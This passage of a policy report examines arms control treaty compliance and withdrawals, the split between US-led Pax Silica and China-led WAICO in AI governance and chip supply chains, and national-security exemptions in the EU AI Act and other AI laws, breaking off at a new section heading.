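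Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if it would reveal any militarily significant breach in time to respond. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty probably met that standard until 2001, when the right to inspect expired.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After Washington identified it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. NATO governments backed the American finding, though most of the evidence was secret. Russia made counter-accusations, chiefly that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington answered that they lacked the necessary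 software and equipment. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test made Russia's complaint more plausible but did not prove that the Romanian launchers could do the same.

Governments have misjudged treaty compliance before. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union was exceeding a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. President Reagan broke the tie by alleging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site and a correction for its geology. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, believes politics influenced the original finding. In the INF dispute, the two sides never agreed on an equivalent measurement. Russia displayed the missile's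 canister in January 2019, but American officials stayed away, saying that a display could not establish the missile's range.

China was the other reason for the treaty's end. It had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. American officials cited both China and the Russian breach to explain their decision to leave, and outsiders can't easily tell which weighed more. Russia afterwards said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but it dropped that promise in August 2025.

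### Leaving under "supreme interests"

The United States left the INF and ABM treaties lawfully, under a withdrawal clause that dates back to the test ban treaty. The test ban treaty's text, hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Later treaties copied the formula, often with six months' notice and a duty to describe the events. The word "decides" makes the clause self-judging. In 2001 the United States cited the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction by hostile states and terrorists as its reason for leaving the ABM Treaty.

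North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause most aggressively. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the demands of nuclear inspectors. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were the "extraordinary events" that the clause requires. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that the withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. The other members have never settled whether North Korea is still legally a party. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

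In 1997 North Korea had also tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN refused to accept the withdrawal, and North Korea apparently gave in, since it submitted an overdue report in 2000 (Helfer, *Terminating Treaties*). The wording of the two treaties may have mattered, but so did the stakes, because submitting a late human rights report is a much smaller concession than giving up nuclear weapons.

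The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a stricter exit clause. A departing state must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 and left between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. All five states border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and cited the threat from it. Ukraine could not withdraw from the mine ban because it was at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

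These departures fit Nzelibe's argument in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018) that states rarely quit a treaty when their partners can retaliate in kind. Poland's partners in the mine ban were never going to lay mines against it, and the neighbour it feared had not joined the ban. Nzelibe also argues that treaties last longer if they were controversial at home, because the groups that fought for them will defend them later. He compares trade, investment and criminal-court treaties, so his findings may not apply to arms control.

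### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the two countries stopped exchanging data, but both appear to have stayed near the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a State Department finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

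In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) reports that Trump that day described the treaty as badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and called for a better one. The claim of gross violation is hard to reconcile with his own government's findings on warhead numbers, though Washington did consider Russia's suspension of the treaty a breach.

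Six days later, Foreign Minister Lavrov said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials wanted any new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part, arguing that the two larger powers should cut their arsenals first.

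Little has changed since. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva acknowledged that Washington had not officially announced any increase in warheads, but accused it of preparing one (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

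Any restraint between the United States and Russia now depends on each country's fear of what the other could do. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, while the submarines would take many months. Neither country has inspectors at the other's bases who could report whether loading had begun.

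### What went with survival

Helfer's count of treaty withdrawals is the largest body of evidence on how often states leave treaties. The withdrawal rate held roughly steady or fell slightly over the postwar decades, even after allowing for the growing number of ratifications. The count is of limited use for arms control because it covers treaties on every subject and records only formal exits. A count of this kind would miss the Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia's years-long suspension of the treaty on conventional forces, and the expiry of New START.

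The nine agreements in the table are more relevant, but comparing them can mislead. Three of the treaties with the most intrusive inspections have ended, while the biological convention, which has none, is still in force. States insist on inspections where a breach would hurt them badly, and those are also the treaties they are most likely to quarrel over. This is a likelier explanation for the pattern than verification itself harming treaties. While INF inspections lasted, they gave each side good grounds for believing that the other was destroying its missiles. Because the biological convention had no inspections, the Soviet Union could hide an entire weapons industry.

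Low military value fits the record better as an explanation. The superpowers gave up nuclear tests that they could move underground, biological weapons that at least one of them no longer wanted, and chemical weapons, which add little for a state that has nuclear ones.

A shared interest in restraining other countries also helped agreements survive. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the NPT let them keep their own. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the test ban slowed the spread by making tests much more expensive. But a country outside a treaty can also weaken it, as China did with the INF Treaty and with efforts to replace New START. A limit on American and Chinese AI could be weakened in the same way if another country came close to catching up.

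This record has a selection problem, because rivals mainly sign agreements they already find tolerable. The test ban may have lasted sixty years because it required little of the superpowers, in which case its survival is not evidence of whether a more demanding treaty would have lasted. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample, since the Soviet Union gave up a great deal. But Mikhail Gorbachev signed it while he was trying to wind down the rivalry, and it collapsed after the rivalry had returned.

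Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the features occur together. The agreements that survived demanded little of the superpowers' main forces and were also open to every state, so a power that withdrew would have had to answer to many partners, not just one. The table also omits treaties that failed during negotiation, such as the one sought in the talks on anti-satellite weapons, which are just as relevant to what rivals will accept.

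## How AI governance is dividing between the United States and China

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Three years later, each leads its own international AI initiative, and the US State Department has drafted a letter to tell partner countries that they cannot belong to both.

People who describe the world as divided over AI often conflate different domestic rules, rival institutions and split supply chains. Countries can regulate AI differently at home and still cooperate abroad. They can also found rival organisations, which may share some members. A split supply chain is a deeper division, because a laboratory in one group of countries may be unable to buy or rent the other group's chips.

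Countries do not divide the same way on every issue. The European Union belongs to the American supply-chain coalition but regulates AI far more heavily than the United States does. Malaysia is a founding member of China's organisation, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American AI chips, which helps the United States enforce its export controls.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace") in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed first. By the second summit in June 2026, the coalition had 24 member countries, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), and 35 countries had endorsed a looser statement on the opportunities of AI. Italy signed in July. In November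 the coalition had 26 member countries and the EU, counting the Netherlands, which at first took part without signing.

The declaration is not binding, so members promise little that is enforceable. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that they gain access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and that the framework pushes them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls. American investment and a place in the supply chain attract countries with minerals or factories to offer.

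So far the public money is modest. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million American fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how Washington will finance and monitor them. Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* (2026) cites a figure of $285.9 billion for private investment in American AI in 2025, more than 1,100 times the size of the proposed fund.

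As a member of Pax Silica, the Philippines agreed in April 2026 to host a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. The head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he had wanted legal certainty for investors.

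The EU signed in June after settling an internal disagreement with France. The European Commission presented membership as compatible with its plans for technological independence, but Yurieva considers it an open question whether the two will be compatible in practice. Dutch officials and companies worried more specifically that further limits on sales to China would reduce business for ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

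In November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The ten signatories make up well under half the membership, which may mean that only a core wants closer coordination, though others could still sign later.

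### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Nine more had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV named eight of the nine, reporting that Dominica signed on 30 July and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day.

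China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". In practice, the emphasis is on helping poorer countries. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, so the pledge alone is unlikely to tie anyone closely to Chinese technology, though cheap Chinese models may do more.

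WAICO's powers are much less clear than its aims. The ministry's account summarises the agreement without reproducing it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision that did not attach the text either. Neither document shows how members vote, whether the organisation can bind them, how a state leaves, or whether military and intelligence work is exempt.

The agreement is also at an early stage. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve it, nearly four months after the signing. Signing a treaty usually signals an intention to join, and most countries still have to complete their own procedures before the agreement binds them.

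China places the organisation outside the UN system but close to it. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said every nation needed a seat at the table. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) was less enthusiastic, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

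The principle behind the organisation probably limits how much it can ask of members. In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting in July, China urged countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and right to choose their own path (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). A body built on that idea can admit almost any government, because none has to change its laws to join. But it would have trouble objecting if a member used AI at home in ways that others found dangerous.

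WAICO is legally stronger than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty rather than a declaration. But the United States, which leads Pax Silica, controls access to the best chips. A country that ignored the declaration would break no law, but it could have more trouble getting its next chip licence.

### Who belongs to both

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai and praised China's leadership in founding WAICO. Reuters reported in August that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

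The signatories' names support that, with some uncertainty. Accounts by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, TV BRICS, AsiaOne, China Economic Review and CCTV together name 27 of WAICO's 38 members. Of those 27, only Kazakhstan is also in Pax Silica. Seven of the other 11 are African, going by the regional totals, and Pax Silica has no African members, so at most four more countries could belong to both. Some membership lists include Singapore in WAICO, which would bring the overlap to two countries.

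Either number is low. Excluding the United States and China, 191 UN members could have joined either initiative. Pax Silica has 25 of them and WAICO has 37. If countries had joined at random, about five would be in both (25 × 37 ÷ 191). Much of the shortfall probably comes from older alignments, since Japan was never likely to be a founding member of a Chinese-led body, nor Cuba of an American-led one. The small overlap therefore shows that AI diplomacy follows existing friendships, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI is creating new divisions.

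By the same count, about 130 UN members have signed neither text in their own name, which also weakens the idea that the world is split into two camps. Around 20 of these are EU states, which the EU's signature covers in some sense. Even without them, more than half the world's governments have signed neither text.

The letter that Reuters described in August would put pressure on countries caught between the United States and China. Addressed to the 35 countries that endorsed the June statement, it says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and calls the Pax Silica declaration a commitment, "not merely a membership subscription". The letter never names China, but Washington would exclude countries that also joined the Chinese framework, according to the Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026).

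There is no public confirmation that the United States sent the undated draft, and the State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China responded that making countries choose sides would hold back global progress and serve nobody, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

The 35 governments' conduct since then is hard to interpret. At least eight of WAICO's nine new members had signed two weeks before the draft leaked, so they can't have been defying the American demand, although the headline of Stanciuc's August article presents WAICO's growth as coinciding with it. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still gave the number of founding members as 38, and Kazakhstan still appeared in both groups. Governments may have decided to wait, or the July conference may have attracted everyone who was ready to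 sign.

Here, a bloc means a group that penalizes a member for joining the other side. Expelling Kazakhstan or denying it investment would be such a penalty. Until Washington does something like this, Pax Silica's membership rules are looser than its diplomats' language suggests.

### How chip controls split the technology

In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls that require a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, can therefore need a US licence to supply a restricted Chinese customer, even from its factories in Taiwan.

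The American chip designer Nvidia then made a version for China with slower connections between chips, which kept it under the 2022 limit. A year later, the US government rewrote the limit to cover that version too. In 2025 President Trump loosened the controls, allowing Nvidia to sell China some chips that his own government had blocked, in return for a share of the revenue. Chinese officials, however, discouraged local companies from buying them, so both governments have contributed to the split.

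Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them train models without importing anything. An American rule targeting this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely.

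The rule may also force data-centre owners in other countries, such as those in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, to choose between Chinese customers and easy access to American chips. This choice is closer to the one in the State Department's letter than anything in the Pax Silica declaration is, and it comes with a legal penalty.

Over time, export controls can lead the two countries to build AI on different hardware and software. Chinese developers have turned to Huawei chips, which run on Huawei's own software instead of Nvidia's. Moving a large model between the two takes engineering work because programmers have tuned its code for one kind of chip. Each year Chinese engineers spend on Huawei's system improves its tools and makes a return to Nvidia less attractive. A later agreement could lift the export controls quickly, but returning to shared hardware would take longer.

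China has responded mainly by restricting mineral exports. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025. Stanciuc describes China's near-monopolies on these minerals as a weapon that Beijing has already used in the tariff war, which helps explain why Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed Washington. China is also considering limits on foreign access to its AI models, according to ChinaTechNews. Such limits would be hard to reconcile with its presentation of its cheap open models at the UN as a public good.

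Chinese models with published weights are the main evidence against a complete split. A hospital in Brazil or a start-up in California can download them and run them on American chips, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily take the copies back. The division is therefore much deeper in chips than in models, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing weights.

Yurieva reports that private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than 23 times that in China, although this figure excludes China's large state funds. European private equity and venture capital firms invested $6.8 billion in AI companies in the EU and $6.21 billion in American ones. European investors had ties to the American industry well before the EU signed any agreement.

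### Different rules at home

Countries also divide differently on domestic AI law, where the EU is in some respects closer to China than to the United States. China has no single equivalent of the EU AI Act, but it has binding rules on particular uses, including a requirement since 2025 to label AI-generated content. The United States has no general federal AI law, and its representatives argued at the UN in July that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

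Chinese and European rules are only partly alike, because Chinese rules also serve political censorship and European ones protect individual rights. Still, the resemblance shows why different rules are weak evidence of a geopolitical split. American and European companies have sold each other software for decades under very different privacy laws. Differences become more serious when one side treats the other's rules as a hostile act, or when a product that is legal in one market is banned in the other.

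### The forums both powers still attend

The two powers' choices at five large international meetings since 2023 do not follow a steady pattern.

| Meeting | Text or decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Declaration on risks from advanced AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety | Signed | Did not sign |
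| Paris summit, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Declaration on the impact of AI | Signed | Signed |

At the UN, the United States and China began by cooperating on two non-binding General Assembly resolutions. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China as a co-sponsor. In July the United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity.

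About 60 countries signed the Paris statement in February 2025, including France, India and Japan. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President J. D. Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. He directed his complaint at Europe as much as at China, so the American refusal is not clear evidence of rivalry with Beijing. A new president had also changed American policy since Bletchley.

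The vote on the UN scientific panel divided the United States from its allies even more clearly. In August 2025 the General Assembly had agreed by consensus to create two bodies: a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's effects, and the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments. When the Assembly later voted on appointing the experts, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China. Several of them were already in Pax Silica or joined it within months, so they apparently saw no conflict between joining an American supply chain and supporting a UN panel.

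The New Delhi declaration brought the United States and China back to a common text by relying on voluntary initiatives without concrete commitments. Some 86 countries endorsed it. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India also joined the Pax Silica coalition there, signing a coalition document in the same week as the common declaration.

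In July 2026 American and Chinese representatives set out opposing views at the UN dialogue while their governments prepared for separate bilateral talks on AI. These meetings keep both powers talking and may give smaller countries a common body of evidence. They haven't yet produced a rule that restrains either power, and the texts both have signed resemble the arms control agreements that lasted because they required little of their members.

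### Two camps, overlapping forums or ordinary fragmentation

Those who see two camps forming base their view mainly on chips and the State Department's language. Yurieva considers two camps one of three possible futures. In another, the EU stays in Pax Silica while continuing to regulate and build its own industry, which she thinks is the EU's most likely course. In the third, some countries set up regional alternatives. She concludes that the world is moving away from a common framework, with one coalition organising infrastructure and another organising governance. The split is less clear than this, since Pax Silica also coordinates export policy and China also wants to sell infrastructure.

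Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue for improving the existing overlapping institutions and strengthening the links between them. They think competition between states makes a powerful central body for AI unrealistic, and that international organisations already have trouble functioning. The vote on the scientific panel supports their case, because governments on both sides of the supply-chain divide backed the panel. The American vote against the panel weakens it, because an overlapping system can include almost every country and still leave out the one with the most advanced models.

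Others regard fragmentation as normal and sometimes useful. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied the history of trade, environmental and security regimes and found that a central institution can save effort and carry more political weight, but may also be slow and brittle. It has to trade off strict rules against wide membership, and a badly designed one could be worse than none. A fragmented system lets countries try several approaches, but also lets them choose the forum with the weakest requirements. They expected fragmentation to persist, and recommended monitoring whether the separate parts began to organise themselves.

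Kazakhstan fits any of these views. It could be an early casualty of the split between the two camps, a link between them, or a country seeking American investment and Chinese training at the same time. Much depends on what members of one group can still get from the other. If Washington refuses chips to countries because they joined WAICO, or if WAICO adopts technical standards that American products cannot meet, the institutions will start to divide countries along the same line as the supply chain. A government would then find it hard to remain in both, even if their texts allow it.

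In November, the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily also complained that AI governance was badly fragmented and gave developing countries too little voice. It presented WAICO as part of the remedy. But WAICO is another organisation to deal with for countries that belong to neither initiative.

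## What AI laws and treaties leave out for national security

Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI have mostly exempted national security from their rules. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and the United States all leave military and intelligence uses out of their main AI rules, as does the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. The wording of the exemptions differs, which affects who can question a government that calls something a security matter.

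### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains two main exclusions. The first covers areas outside EU law and protects member states' powers over national security. The second, which would exempt the French analyst, covers selling, deploying or using a system "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" constrains sellers more than users, as Recital 24 explains in the text published by the Council of the EU. (A recital explains a law's purpose and guides courts, but it cannot override an article.) A company must make a system comply with the Act if it sells the system to both an army and shopping centres, but not if it sells only to armies. An intelligence service, or a private firm working for it, can take the shopping-centre version and use it, "with or without modification", without the Act applying to that use.

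It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a single search that serves two purposes. An intelligence service might search images for a bomb-maker, partly to stop an attack and partly to help prosecutors. The word "exclusively" most naturally means that the Act applies. But recital 24 omits the word, which gives a government some room to argue that one security purpose is enough for the exemption.

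Because Article 2(3) is a scope exclusion, it also exempts national-security uses from new rules as soon as the EU adopts them, so the exemption can grow without any change to its text. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. An intelligence service that used such a system to discredit a foreign official would not breach that ban.

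### One camera system, two users

Suppose a police force in an EU city buys software that compares faces on live street cameras with a watchlist. The supplier must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The police may identify people in public places in real time only in situations that the Act lists. Recital 33 describes these as searches for certain victims of crime, searches for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and threats to life or of a terrorist attack.

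Even in those situations, a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can begin first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

A year later, the country's intelligence service connects to the same cameras to find out who is meeting a foreign diplomat. The software and the passers-by are the same, but under the Act the service needs no listed crime and no approval, and it does not have to notify the regulator. Other laws still apply. National legislation may require a warrant, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects privacy. How much these laws protect the passers-by depends largely on the country.

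Suppose the police want to find a burglar. Burglary is not on the Act's list, so they cannot search for him live. If they ask the intelligence service to run the search, the Act still forbids it, since the purpose is still law enforcement. If the service happens to notice the burglar during its own search and tells the police, the answer is less clear, because the Act regulates the use of AI systems and not tips between agencies.

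It is hard to find out which of these happened. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and regulators can ask the police for theirs, but they have no right to ask for logs of the service's searches. Improper sharing would probably become known only through a leak, a court case or the service's own overseers.

### How national security entered the Act

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, left out much less, excluding only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council (where the member governments negotiate EU laws), proposed a compromise text that also excluded national security. The group responded with an amendment meant to keep the Act's coverage in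 line with fundamental rights.

The governments stuck to the wider exclusion. France pressed hardest for it, according to Council documents obtained by the journalists' group Investigate Europe. The European Parliament's 2023 position kept the Commission's narrower military wording. According to Verfassungsblog, the decision came in the final stages of the negotiations between the institutions. The final text added national security to the exclusion, as the governments wanted, but restored for the Parliament the word "exclusively", which the Council's version had dropped.

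### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". "Related to" is much looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". But the exclusion is optional, so a government could still apply the convention to its intelligence services.

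The article adds an understanding that these activities will respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. This preserves a state's existing duties but creates no new ones. The state can still avoid the convention's own requirements, such as assessing the risks of AI systems and giving people a way to challenge their effects.

The remaining duty therefore varies by country. A person British intelligence monitors with AI can eventually complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Like Britain, the United States has signed the AI convention, but it is outside that court's jurisdiction and has not accepted individual complaints under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

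Article 3(4) separately excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention, without mentioning human rights. Other international law still applies to armed forces. The exclusion's wording is nearly the same as that of a sentence in the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute.

Several governments wanted broad exemptions from the convention. The United States, an observer in the talks, also wanted its duties to fall mainly on public bodies. In early 2024, civil-society groups urged the negotiators not to exempt companies or security agencies. The final text lets each state choose how to address private companies' activities.

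The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, a step the Council of Europe (2026) also announced. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the EU is not a member, at least four more signatories must ratify, including three members.

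When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would meet its duties concerning private companies by applying the AI Act. A contractor that analyses images for an intelligence service is therefore likely to fall outside both the treaty and the Act, which also excludes such work.

### Exemptions in national laws

Countries define their national-security exclusions differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines the exclusion by purpose and leaves the details to a presidential decree. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 names the bodies whose security and defence work it excludes, including the intelligence services and the armed forces. The American rules for federal agencies, which the White House budget office issued in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, define the exclusion by type of computer system. They exclude AI that is part of a "national security system", a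 category that includes intelligence, weapons and classified systems but not routine payroll or personnel software.

| Rules | Kind of exemption | Who decides that it applies | Review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Scope exclusion, by purpose | The user or seller at first | Courts, on where the line runs | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Optional scope exclusion for security; automatic one for defence | Each state | No court of its own | None |
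| US memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | Scope exclusion, by type of system | The agency, using a definition in statute | Mostly internal, plus Congress | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Scope exclusion for AI solely for defence or security | The government, by decree | No special procedure | None |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | Scope exclusion, by body and purpose | The law names the bodies | Constitutional rights still apply | None |
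| Vietnam, AI law of 2025 | Scope exclusion for work solely for defence, security or cryptography | No special procedure | No special procedure | None |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | No security clause; the rules cover only services to the public | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

China reaches a similar result without an exemption. Its rules on generative AI apply only to companies that offer services to the public, so they don't cover a military laboratory that builds a model for its own use. Where the rules mention national security, they prohibit companies from generating content that endangers it.

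None of the exemptions in the table has a sunset clause. The American exemption has also survived a change of administration. President Biden's 2024 memorandum excluded national security systems, and so did the Trump administration's replacement. This is good evidence that the clauses last, but the oldest of these AI rules dates only from 2023.

It will be hard to learn whether governments are using the exemptions more often. Nobody has to announce that an AI system falls outside a law's scope, so there is no register of uses to count.

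### What applies instead

In war, international humanitarian law applies to AI as it does to other weapons. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, which include China and Russia, to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret. Humanitarian law does not regulate peacetime intelligence work.

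Governments have also issued political declarations about military AI, none of them binding.

| Declaration | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

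Well under half of the roughly 85 countries at the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. The fall in support is partly due to a change in American policy, and countries that stayed away from one declaration may still follow the principles of another. Even so, the two leading AI powers no longer have a text that both support.

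### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people. During the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

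Halfway through that conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports this outcome as the least they could all accept. Talks will continue until 2028.

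Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but against one in 2025, which makes the second account plausible.

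The supporters could negotiate a treaty in a forum without a consensus rule, as other governments did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but one that the states whose weapons worry them most would not join.

### National directives

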